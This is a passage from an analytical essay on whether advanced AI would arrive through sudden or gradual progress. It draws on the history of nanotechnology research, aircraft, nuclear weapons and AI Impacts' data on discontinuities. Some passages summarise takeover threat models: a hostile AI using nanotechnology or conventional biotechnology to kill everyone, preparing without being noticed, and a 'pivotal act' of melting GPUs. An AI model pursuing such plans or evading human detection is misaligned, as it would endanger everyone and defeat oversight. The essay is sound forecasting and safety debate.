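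Later critics have focused on diamond and similar materials, which the Nanofactory Collaboration preferred because they are strong and stiff. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* responds to Yudkowsky's view that machines with stronger bonds could greatly outperform living cells by distinguishing several kinds of strength. A large diamond crystal, for example, resists impact less well than some protein materials, and badly fused diamond crystals could crumble like sand. Strong bonds also help little if they connect large molecules at only a few points, like thick steel beams with tiny welds. *grey goo is unlikely* adds that a microscopic machine can't keep one part much hotter than another, so it couldn't work like most 3D printers, which melt material and squeeze it through a nozzle.

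These objections reduce the advantage that such machines might have over bacteria, but they don't rule the machines out. They also apply mainly to particular designs. Yudkowsky used the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" for the machines he feared. Max H, who commented on titotal's essay, read this as shorthand for organisms that combine biological machinery with materials that only factories now make. The objections to pure diamond machines don't rule out most of that wider range, but a proposal this broad gives an engineer little to check.

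titotal doesn't claim that molecular factories are impossible either, and guesses that if they can exist, they won't consist of diamond. The essay's main complaint is that people treat "not proven to be impossible" as though it meant "inevitable".

### What the laboratory work achieved

The strongest evidence that development would be slow comes from the Nanofactory Collaboration's history, which titotal reconstructed from its papers and from correspondence with the experimental physicist Philip Moriarty. Its chief members, the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, planned to place a few atoms on diamond, then build complicated structures, run many tools at once, and finally build a factory. They hoped to complete the first three stages by 2023 and sell working factories by 2030.

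Nearly everyone in the group worked on theory. In one study, they simulated a tool designed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. With the better of the two tip materials, the tool failed in four out of five trials. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The calculations also showed that two tools could fuse if their loaded ends met, a serious problem for a factory with billions of them.

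Moriarty, at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team, having criticised the proposal in detail before agreeing to test it. His team began in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but got only a few blurred images of its surface. Diamond damaged the microscope's tip, and repairs were slow because the team had to restore it on a different material. They then moved to silicon, which is easier to work with, and flipped a tiny switch by mechanical force. As far as titotal could discover, the project ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

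This is a real example of a missing part that nobody had counted. The group had designed tools and calculated how they would behave, but it couldn't see the surface well enough to tell whether a placement had succeeded. It therefore couldn't test the tools or any scheme for rejecting faulty modules. The theorists probably wouldn't have found the problem by improving their simulations, because the limitation was in the microscope.

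Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used a probe of this kind to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure. Researchers had been able to push single atoms around a surface for 33 years, but picking atoms up and putting them down is much harder. titotal guesses that at the current rate of research a factory is at least sixty years away, if one is ever built. Earlier optimistic forecasts were wrong. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and cited a rough estimate of 2015 from Drexler.

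Still, ten months' work by one team is little evidence of what a large programme could do, and the collaboration had much less money than it wanted. The history shows that existing methods are far from a factory, but not how many of the remaining problems a thousandfold increase in effort would solve.

### Partial nanotechnology in use

Some forms of molecular engineering already work, and each has some of the functions of Drexler's factory. Biotechnology is by far the most valuable. Since 1982, people with diabetes have been able to buy human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria. These bacteria place molecules in a chosen order, correct many of their own errors, feed on simple nutrients and copy themselves. Their main limitation is that they can make only what the chemistry of life allows.

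Christiano could point to biotechnology as a precursor that has been enormously valuable despite lacking part of what full nanotechnology could do. It also arrived gradually, and many companies and countries learned to use it. Yudkowsky could reply that the materials biotechnology can't work with, and the much higher speed that Drexler predicts for nanotechnology, would account for nearly all of the difference in power between the two. Both could be right. Biotechnology has changed medicine without giving any country dominance over the others, which suggests that a technology with a large share of nanotechnology's functions can bring great benefits without a decisive advantage.

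Protein design extends this range a little by producing molecules that evolution never made. The biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and in 2022 South Korea approved a Covid-19 vaccine based on a designed protein. AI now does much of the design. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task usually done with specialised programs.

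In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The same report notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, gave a rate of 19 percent. The two figures come from separate studies, so they don't show that RFdiffusion is better.

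In a second, easier test, the models rewrote the sequences of existing proteins whose shapes were already known to work. Of 182 new versions of six nanobodies, which are small relatives of antibodies, 128 (70 percent) bound. Of 272 new versions of pieces of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66 percent) bound. In a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7 percent of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8 percent of RFdiffusion's.

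An 11 percent success rate is very useful to a laboratory that can test its designs. If every design had the same independent chance, testing twenty would give a 90 percent chance of at least one that binds. But if a machine needed twenty new proteins, each of which had to stick to a different partner, and the designer had only one attempt at the whole machine, the chance of success would be less than one in a billion billion. Testing the proteins separately would make the same success rate practical, as it did for the modules, because the laboratory would need about 184 designs on average.

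The parts of a molecular factory would also have to do much more than stick to a target, because they would need to move, carry loads, react at the right moment and work together for a long time. The OpenAI tests measured none of this, so the 11 percent figure can't be used to estimate how much of molecular nanotechnology AI has mastered.

DNA nanotechnology is better at making shapes. Researchers can design DNA strands that fold themselves into cubes, spheres and flasks, and one team used a DNA device to target tumours in mice. titotal considers this the most promising area of the field, though still some way from use in patients. Because the strands fold themselves, no machine has to position the parts, which avoids the problem of tools sticking to what they place. But the builder has to work with DNA and similar molecules, which are much softer than the parts Drexler wants.

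Moving single atoms gives the greatest control but has had the smallest practical effect. In 1990, IBM researchers reported spelling the company's name with xenon atoms, and in 2003 another team moved chosen silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. Chemists have also made "nanocars", single molecules with four wheels, which reach 300 nanometres an hour when driven by a microscope tip. At that speed, a nanocar would take about eight years to cross the width of a finger. A British team has built a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule and puts it down elsewhere, but somebody has to change the chemicals in the surrounding solution to drive each movement.

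These technologies don't amount to a nearly complete factory. Bacteria can copy themselves but can't build with diamond or steel, and a microscope can move a chosen atom but can't make anything in quantity. Nobody has a way to combine these strengths, because each method relies on conditions that rule out others. Bacteria need water, for example, while the most precise microscope work takes place in a vacuum. Drexler hopes to solve this in stages, using molecular machines that work in liquid to build more controllable tools, which would then build better ones. titotal doubts that this solves the hard part, since a soft biological machine would have the same problem of sticky tools as a rigid computer-controlled one.

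### Reasoning and experiment

AI might shorten this path by thinking faster about the same evidence or by needing less evidence. Yudkowsky's argument in Ngo and Yudkowsky is mostly about the quality of thinking. When Ngo asked him what mental steps inventing nanotechnology would require, he listed giving up the generalisations that had guided earlier answers, finding new ways to represent a problem, working out which questions to ask and planning how to answer them. An AI would have to do this in unfamiliar fields, with too few examples to learn from.

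Yudkowsky doubted that any system could invent nanotechnology by "shallow" thinking, his word for what GPT-3 did when it recombined patterns from its training. He asked why a system powerful enough to invent it would not also notice itself and the humans around it. On this view, the ability to finish the design comes with abilities that make the AI dangerous, so a safe system that does nine-tenths of the thinking isn't a reliable step towards a safe system that does all of it.

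He acknowledged that people are bad at judging which tasks need deep thought. Many overestimated how much Go would need and underestimated how much driverless cars would. Each time machines master a task with shallow methods, the list of tasks that seem to need depth gets shorter. But he thought science at the level of inventing nanotechnology would stay on the list until general AI arrived. He and Ngo both expected machines to find mathematics easier than science, so in their view an AI could be excellent at mathematics but unable to invent nanotechnology.

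Ngo described two ways discovery might work. In one, a scientist deliberately chooses hypotheses and tests them. In the other, insights come from pattern-matching that has little to do with any goal. Yudkowsky said the first was true and the second false, because insights come to people whose past successes and failures have taught them where to look. Ngo agreed that the first probably describes human scientists, but thought this might be because people did not evolve to do science. He compared an alternative arrangement to sport, where a coach decides what to practise and the player relies almost entirely on trained intuition.

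A partial capability would accomplish a great deal if Ngo's alternative is workable and human scientists could direct an AI that has excellent chemical intuition but no plans of its own. OpenAI's protein tests look somewhat like this. People chose the targets, a general model proposed shapes, specialised models filled in the sequences, and laboratory experiments showed which designs worked. But the task was already well understood, so the tests don't show whether the same arrangement could produce the new concepts that Yudkowsky considers necessary.

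titotal's objection is that even excellent thinking has to wait for experiments. Nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for large groups of atoms, so simulations rely on approximations, and good ones can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. In the laboratory, people have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment. They also have to work out why the last experiment failed, which may have nothing to do with the theory. An AI can play huge numbers of games of Go in a minute, but it can't run experiments at that speed. Automated laboratories could help, but somebody would first have to build them without nanotechnology.

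A commenter called Veedrac replied that these are difficulties for human researchers, and are little evidence of what would stop a far more intelligent system. Only a physical limit, such as a reaction that needs more energy than a small machine can store, would constrain both. Veedrac also objected to the argument from slow simulations. Predicting how a protein folds is extremely hard in the worst case, but useful shortcuts exist for real proteins, and there could be shortcuts for molecular machines too. Another commenter, Portia, answered that the problems humans have met are the only solid evidence, since any problems an AI would meet are hypothetical.

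Protein folding gives some support to each side. AlphaFold found such shortcuts, but DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over half a century. No similar collection exists for machines that place reactive molecules, and Moriarty's team couldn't even get a clear image to start one. An AI that learns like AlphaFold would need people or robots to do many experiments first. A more efficient AI might need only a few dozen well-chosen experiments, but there is no good evidence about how few would be enough.

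Experiments needn't make progress slow if they can run in parallel. A programme of a thousand one-week experiments would take 19 years if each one depended on the result of the last. If the longest chain of dependent experiments was only fifty, a laboratory with enough equipment could finish in just under a year. An AI that reasoned better would shorten the chain by predicting more of the results. Better reasoning would help less when an instrument was missing, as in Nottingham, because building the instrument would itself take experiments.

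titotal estimates that the work would take sixty years at the present pace, and Amdahl's law limits how much of that time faster thinking could save. If thinking and calculating take up nine-tenths of it, speeding them up would still leave at least six years of laboratory work, unless better planning shortened that too. If they take up half, at least thirty years would remain. titotal gives no such breakdown, and the sixty-year figure is a guess.

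An AI with an almost finished design would have to order equipment and run laboratories for its experiments, and titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of noticing and stopping it. Another commenter, faul_sname, said that the story in which AI kills everyone without visible preparation seems to depend on nanotechnology that needs no slow experiments. Veedrac replied that Yudkowsky often denies that his case depends on nanotechnology. Veedrac expected a hostile AI to prefer simpler methods that already work, such as conventional biotechnology, for practical reasons.

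## Gradual improvement in aircraft and the cases that broke the pattern

Nobody has built a molecular factory, so there is no record of how one becomes more useful as its missing parts are added. Aircraft went through that process in public over about half a century, and Yudkowsky and Christiano both used them as an example in 2021.

### Before 17 December 1903

By 1900, inventors had working examples of most of what an aeroplane needs, but no one had combined them in one machine. A century earlier, the English baronet George Cayley had worked out the basic layout of fixed wings for lift, a tail for stability and a separate source of thrust. In 1853 one of his gliders carried a man across a small valley. In the 1890s the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides, the longest about 250 metres, before a crash killed him.

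Others had engines but little control. In 1890 Clément Ader's steam-powered machine hopped about 50 metres in France, at a height of some 20 centimetres. Hiram Maxim's three-and-a-half-ton machine lifted off its test track in England in 1894, broke a guard rail and came to a stop. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-powered model for most of a mile in 1896. The US War Department then gave him $50,000 to build an aircraft that could carry a pilot. It fell into the Potomac River in October 1903, and again on 8 December.

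Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Ohio, concentrated on control and built three gliders before they built an engine. When published figures for lift didn't match their own flights, they tested about 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel. Their 1902 glider could turn reliably, and its longest glide was 622 feet. They then built a larger machine, the Flyer, with two propellers and a twelve-horsepower engine. On 17 December 1903 they made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina:

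| Pilot | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Orville | 120 feet | 12 seconds |
| Wilbur | about 175 feet | 12 seconds |
| Orville | about 200 feet | 15 seconds |
| Wilbur | 852 feet | 59 seconds |

A gust then rolled the Flyer over and wrecked it, and it never flew again.

Level flight has a sharp threshold, because the lift on the wings has to equal the machine's weight. The lift is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, v^2 S\, C_L$$

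where ρ is the density of the air, $v$ is the machine's speed through it, $S$ is the area of the wings, and $C_L$ depends on their shape and angle. At 90 percent of the necessary speed, with the same wings at the same angle, a machine gets only 81 percent of the lift it needs and stays on the ground. The Flyer barely cleared this threshold. Its top speed was about 30 miles an hour, and the brothers launched it into a wind of more than 20, so on the first flight it crossed the sand at about 7.

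A glider gets its speed by descending, so gravity can replace an engine for a few seconds. The Wright brothers' best glide of 1902 was longer than three of their four powered flights on 17 December 1903 and 73 percent as long as the fourth. Measured by distance, the engine was a modest improvement that day, but on 5 October 1905 an improved Flyer flew 24 miles, which their glider could not have done from any hill.

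### Thirty-two years to a profit

The 1905 flight lasted 39 minutes. Nobody else stayed up in an aeroplane for even one minute until November 1907, so the Wrights had a technical lead of at least two years, but they gained little from it. They wanted a contract before showing anyone the machine, governments wanted to see it first, and the brothers didn't fly between October 1905 and May 1908. The US Army bought an aeroplane from them for $30,000 in August 1909, shortly after Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in a French one.

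The first scheduled airline to use aeroplanes opened on 1 January 1914. It carried one passenger at a time across Tampa Bay, Florida, in 23 minutes for $5. With the help of a city subsidy, it carried about 1,200 people in four months, and it closed when the winter tourists left.

Armies found uses for aircraft sooner than travellers did. French and British pilots tracked the German advance on Paris in September 1914, and the countries at war had built well over 100,000 aircraft by 1918. A daily service between London and Paris began in 1919, but American airlines still carried fewer than 6,000 passengers in 1926, and most of their income came from government mail contracts.

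The Douglas DC-3 changed that. It first flew on 17 December 1935, exactly 32 years after the Flyer, and carried 21 passengers at around 200 miles an hour, about seven times the Flyer's speed. It could go roughly nine thousand times as far as Wilbur's longest flight at Kitty Hawk. C. R. Smith, the president of American Airlines, called it the first aeroplane that could make money just by carrying passengers. American airlines carried more than a million passengers in 1938. On transatlantic routes, aircraft didn't carry more passengers than ships until the late 1950s.

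### Two readings of the Flyer

Christiano focused on the decades after 1903, when aviation became more like an industry as aircraft improved. He said that "you have to make the wright flyer much better before it's important", and thought this also explained why so few people were working on flight. Anyone could see that there were discoveries to make, but nobody expected to get rich from the first one. This reasoning assumes that getting something valuable to work usually takes a great deal of effort, and that people usually put more effort into things with bigger returns. A small team can therefore be the first to get something working, but seldom something that is already worth a fortune.

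Yudkowsky focused on the years before 1903. He agreed that the Wrights had prototypes, but "they weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower". The lift equation supports this, since a machine at 20 percent of the necessary speed would get 4 percent of the necessary lift. He also disputed that heavy investment in a field protects it from surprises. In 1903 the world was spending enormous sums on transport, nearly all of it on railways and ships, and this did not ensure that anyone but the Wrights had a working aeroplane. He expected a dangerous AI to appear the same way, as an odd prototype off to the side of a trillion-dollar industry.

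This objection shows how much Christiano's view depends on where he draws the boundaries of a field. In 1903, many people were working on transport but few on powered flight, and an observer could have called either one "the field". The choice is easy in hindsight, but in AI someone would have to say in advance whether the relevant field is AI in general or a small branch of it that few people are funding.

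Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, summarized the disagreement. In Yudkowsky's view, the Wright Flyer could just start flying without any precedent, and a future AI can just start being generally intelligent. In Christiano's view, AI's equivalent of the Flyer was AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, and the field is now in a long, hard period of improvement like the one that led from the Flyer to commercial aviation.

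Both men are right about aircraft. The Flyer crossed a threshold that its precursors hadn't, but this changed almost nothing outside Kitty Hawk, because a machine that can barely fly is little more useful than one that almost can. Yudkowsky needs a threshold that has a large effect as soon as it is crossed, and aircraft aren't an example. Judging whether such thresholds are common partly requires looking at the history of other technologies.

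### The search for jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace helped to found, searched for cases of sudden rather than gradual progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in areas ranging from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. The researchers collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused a sudden jump, then looked for something measurable that each might have affected and for historical data on it.

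They measured jumps in years. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the invention arrived 95 years early. They counted anything over 10 years as a discontinuity and anything over 100 as a large one. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out.

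They found 88 discontinuities, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14:

| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
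| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

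Several of the cases that broke the pattern had little practical value at first. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*), but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about 1 mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph failed after about a month. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

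Jumps were much more common in single features of products, such as a ship's size, than in other measures. The 16 single-feature trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts found no large jumps in the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job. This is roughly what Christiano would expect, since people work hardest on what matters most to them. But six trends is a small sample, and Grace listed the effect of effort as a question the group hadn't yet examined.

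About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump. The real proportion among all technologies is probably lower, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain one. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a general list on Wikipedia. Sempere relied mostly on encyclopedia articles and personal judgement, and thought that 12 of the 50 (24 percent), including aviation, had seen a big discontinuity. Sempere guessed that about a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the proportion to 8 percent.

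One commenter on Sempere's post objected that a historian who looks hard enough can make almost anything seem gradual, and asked whether progress in large ships had been gradual from the point of view of Tokugawa Japan. American steam warships developed over decades, but Japan met them all at once in 1853. This matters for decisive advantage because a rival who hasn't followed or copied the intermediate versions can face a sudden jump even when the technology itself improved gradually.

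### How gradual progress produced a jump in 1919

The Flyer isn't among the ten events, and the method could not have included it, because the group's airspeed data start in 1903 and so contain no earlier trend for it to break. Between 1903 and 1976, the data show one 19-year discontinuity, in 1956, when the British Fairey Delta 2 set a new speed record.

AI Impacts deliberately left out the first appearance of a technology, because every measure that starts at zero must eventually rise above it. The first scooter of any brand, for example, would count as infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers whether the first example of a technology might still start at a high level. The first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build one as wide as an albatross first. The group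 answers that such features are rarely important, because a new machine that really was a great advance would also cause a jump in some broader existing measure, such as the speed of travel.

The Flyer passes this test, as Christiano would predict. It could fly only a few hundred feet, but even if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Its top speed was about what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909.

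From 1903, aircraft improved in both speed and range for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record, because a plane's speed didn't count until it could fly the shortest crossing, about 1,600 miles. All that progress appeared in the record at once in June 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the record speed for a liner.

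Grace found the same pattern in the missile of 1957. An unpowered projectile has to leave the ground very fast to travel far, and crossing the Atlantic takes a speed of about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in the group's Atlantic series had reached only 288 knots, so the first missile to cross was bound to break the record by a huge margin. Grace points out that anyone who had followed how quickly rockets were improving could have predicted this. The growing range of rockets gave plenty of warning, but people who tracked only the speed of bombers would have missed it.

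Even the 1919 jump was slow to affect ordinary travellers. Alcock and Brown's aeroplane carried two people and crash-landed in an Irish bog. Regular passenger flights across the Atlantic by aeroplane did not begin until 1939.

### Nuclear weapons by weight and by cost

Nuclear weapons are the best historical example for Yudkowsky's view, because even the first ones were far more powerful than anything before them. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from around 0.5 to around 2. For the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, it was about 4,500, even counting the weight of the casing.

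Going from 0.5 to 2 took two doublings of about 500 years each. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more, which would have taken about 5,500 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and finds that the jump was equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Other ways of estimating the earlier trend give more than 3,000 years.

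The main reason is that chemical explosives only rearrange the bonds between atoms, while nuclear ones split atomic nuclei, which releases far more energy. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) lists 4.6 megajoules per kilogram for TNT, 142 for hydrogen (the richest chemical fuel listed), and about 80 million for uranium. Uranium therefore holds some 17 million times as much energy as TNT. The Nagasaki bomb delivered only about one four-thousandth of uranium's energy per kilogram, a very poor first attempt by nuclear standards, but it still beat every chemical explosive by a factor of about two thousand.

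The Flyer, by contrast, was a poor first attempt and no better than a ship. A new technology can start badly and still far outperform the old one if physics allows a large enough gap between them, but such a gap isn't always enough. Jet-propelled cars could in principle go much faster than piston-engine cars, yet the first to take the speed record did so narrowly before jet cars pulled away. Grace suggested that nuclear weapons skipped this stage of narrow improvement because they need a critical mass. With too little uranium or plutonium, the chain reaction dies out, as it did in Fermi's pile before layer 57, so nobody could start with a feeble bomb and improve it.

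A commenter replied that weak nuclear bombs are possible. The American Davy Crockett had a yield of about 10 tons of TNT, and a bomb made from poor-quality plutonium might fizzle. The commenter is right that a nuclear explosion can be small, but the whole Davy Crockett projectile weighed only about 35 kilograms, so it released about 300 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT.

The jump disappears when the explosives are compared by cost. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The early atomic bombs cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT they could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole project is shared among the nine bombs built by 1946. These figures are rough, and they understate the cost of TNT as a weapon because they leave out the cost of making it into bombs. But they don't suggest that nuclear explosives were cheaper at first.

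The atomic bomb did change how much damage one aircraft could do. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated in 1946 that matching the damage at Hiroshima would have taken 220 bombers with ordinary bombs. Yudkowsky noted that someone determined to see business as usual could use such comparisons to dismiss the bomb altogether, since the United States could already destroy cities with large fleets of bombers. Christiano didn't dismiss it, and called nuclear weapons the outer limit of what he found plausible for AI. But he said that the project had taken years and tens of billions of dollars, in the country that was spending the most on weapons. He estimated that the United States accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending, and that the bomb accounted for a couple of percent of American munitions spending.

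About 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget paid for factories and for producing uranium and plutonium, the part of the bomb that was missing. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, argued that people who credit the bomb's suddenness entirely to the physics forget this work. Another accused such accounts of choosing dates and measures to fit a story. The physics and production explanations are compatible, because physics made the first bomb powerful and the slow production of material determined when it arrived. Just before the test in July 1945, the United States had spent nearly all of the money but had not produced a nuclear explosion. Its nearly complete bomb had no military value, except to the extent that enemies might have feared it.

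Nuclear weapons kept improving after the first bomb. By 1961 the Soviet Union had tested one of 50 megatons, about 3,500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?* This fits a wider pattern that Grace found. In 14 of the 15 trends where the pace of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. A sudden advance may therefore be a sign that more are coming, though Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking.

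### Whether base rates apply to AI

Rohin Shah, whose team at Google DeepMind later argued that AI's general abilities will rise fairly smoothly, defended the use of such history in the 2021 conversations. Shah would start with a probability of about 5 percent that a technology makes a very large jump, then adjust it for anything unusual about that technology. When Sempere pointed to 24 percent, Shah thought that was reasonable as the chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's history. But the argument about AI concerns a jump at one particular point, when machines reach roughly human ability. If 24 percent of technologies have a big jump, and it is equally likely to come at any time in a century, the chance of one in a given decade is about 2.4 percent. Shah also thought that sixty years of research had probably used up many of the easy surprises.

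Bensinger didn't think the history of other inventions was such strong evidence. He imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that new physics would one day make bombs able to destroy a city, and asked how likely it was that the first such bomb would destroy the whole Earth. He said that the sizes of past ships and buildings are almost no help, because the answer depends on how the bomb works, not on what people find impressive. Likewise, the effect of the first general AI will depend on what general intelligence can do.

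Physicists faced almost this question in 1942, when Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others settled it by calculating how fast the burning air would lose heat, not by noting that no earlier weapon had destroyed the world. This supports Bensinger where a calculation is available. But nobody can do a similar calculation for general intelligence, so Shah's starting point is harder to dismiss there.

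Shah agreed that entirely new physics would be a good reason to abandon the 5 percent, and asked what corresponded to it in AI. If human-level AI is just a larger version of existing programs, he argued, its arrival is no more special than the first bridge longer than ten metres. Bensinger replied that his argument did not depend on new physics, because humans had already shown what general intelligence can do by taking over the world. He said that worrying about how rarely inventions do that is like walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. Shah compared the question to whether a stranger called Alice keeps a fake skeleton at home. Most people don't, so it starts out unlikely, but it becomes much more likely if Alice runs a haunted house every Halloween. Shah and Bensinger disagreed about whether the human example is evidence that strong.

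Ngo defended part of the historical argument by pointing out that even if bridges and brains have nothing in common, the people who design them do. History may show that great leaps of insight are rare, or that people tend to overestimate how different a new technology will be. Bensinger thought we could infer little from either pattern about how powerful the technology would be, since an atomic bomb produces the same explosion whether it was easy or hard to invent. That seems right about the size of the effect, but Ngo's point is still relevant to how long a field will remain one insight short of the technology, and therefore to how much time rivals have.

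Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, worried that Bensinger's approach would apply to too many other cases. Many start-ups have a plausible story about how they will transform an industry, and whether each story is true also depends on facts about the world that outsiders don't know. Karnofsky couldn't see how to give Yudkowsky's scenario a probability above 5 percent without doing the same for a huge number of these companies' stories. The investor Peter Thiel had backed several start-ups with ambitious plans for physical technology, and Karnofsky didn't think any had come close to fulfilling them. Karnofsky accepted that there were good reasons to think AI might take over the world that didn't apply to the start-ups, but objected to the claim that it would happen in one sudden jump.

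A few days earlier, Yudkowsky had used an example from outside technology to argue against expecting gradual progress. Apple co-founder Steve Jobs could offer enormous sums but still couldn't find a successor 90 percent as good as he was. Billions of people have much the same kind of brain, so anyone who expects every great AI project to have close competitors should also have expected Jobs to have close equivalents. Yudkowsky had made this mistake himself when he spent years writing essays in the hope of producing younger people with his abilities, an attempt he considered largely a failure.

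Christiano saw no contradiction. He expects technologies to develop as they have in the past and people to differ as much as they always have. Batteries, solar panels and robots improve a little each year, and anyone who thinks this gradual progress is an illusion should be surprised every time. Carl Shulman added that people like Jobs are rare for ordinary statistical reasons. Few people are exceptional at one thing and far fewer at several, and small differences between leaders are worth more at large companies. He said the same kind of data suggests that leading technology companies are usually months to a few years ahead of their followers.

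Yudkowsky's example is shaky. His source was his memory of a conversation. Ngo asked for evidence that Jobs had looked hard for anyone other than Tim Cook, and noted that Apple's share price was very healthy under Cook. Yudkowsky's complaint about method is stronger. He suspected that people who expect gradual progress decide which cases count only after they know how each turned out. Christiano's rule of comparing each thing with its own past avoids this problem for batteries. It helps less with the first general AI, which will have no past of its own and whose closest comparison could be earlier programs or human beings.

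### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

The Wrights and their successors could sell something at almost every stage. Crowds paid to watch early pilots, newspapers offered prizes, armies bought scouts, and the post office paid for mail flights long before passenger fares could cover the costs. Each sale helped pay for the next improvement and showed competitors what was possible. A project that has nothing to sell until the last part works lacks this income and doesn't give its rivals the same warning. The atomic bomb was such a project, and a molecular factory might be another.

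Aircraft also did nothing to design or build their successors. The airspeed record rose by an average of 16 miles an hour a year until 1956, but faster aeroplanes didn't make engineers work any faster. The United States built about 300,000 military aircraft during the Second World War, which took some two million workers at the peak. An AI that does research, or a machine that makes copies of itself, could overcome these limits on design and production.

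Finally, most users of aircraft didn't need them to pass an all-or-nothing test. An aeroplane with half the range could still fly half the routes. Yudkowsky's pivotal act is different, because machines that melted only nine-tenths of the world's GPUs would leave rivals with the rest. The closest equivalent in early aviation was the *Daily Mail*'s £10,000 prize for flying across the Atlantic. Harry Hawker and Kenneth Mackenzie-Grieve set out from Newfoundland to win it in May 1919, four weeks before Alcock and Brown. Their engine overheated and they came down in the sea after more than 1,000 miles, beside a passing ship that rescued them, but the *Daily Mail* still gave them £5,000.

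## Gradual improvement in software and AI

Early aviators could sell something at almost every stage, but each improvement meant building another aeroplane. Unfinished software is even easier to sell, because a company can release the parts that work, see what goes wrong and send a correction to every copy at almost no cost. Customers also make up for much of what is missing, as when a driver whose navigation program suggests a closed road takes another route.

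### When a half-reliable program pays

The value of an unreliable program depends heavily on how easily people can check its work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours. An AI tries it first and succeeds with probability $p$. The person spends $c$ hours checking the result, and does the task from scratch if the AI got it wrong. The average time in hours is

$$c + 3(1-p)$$

If checking takes half an hour, the results are:

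| AI's success rate | Person's average time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 h 12 min | none |
| 23% | 2 h 49 min | 6% |
| 46% | 2 h 7 min | 29% |
| 79% | 1 h 8 min | 62% |
| 95% | 39 min | 78% |

The AI starts to save time once its success rate passes one in six, but hardly anyone would notice at first, because the saving starts from zero. After that, the time saved can grow faster than the success rate. Doubling the success rate from 23 to 46 percent more than quadruples the time saved. If checking the AI's work takes as long as doing the task, however, the AI never saves time unless people stop checking.

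Some programs have to be right the first time. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because its guidance software tried to store a number too big for the space allotted. The code came from the Ariane 4, where the number had always fit. The backup computer ran the same code and failed in the same way. Nearly all of the software worked, but the rocket was lost, and correcting the code afterward could not recover it.

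In medicine, checking whether AI works is possible but difficult. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. It had learned to use a doctor's existing prescription for antibiotics as one of its clues. They argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, people adopt AI decades after its invention.

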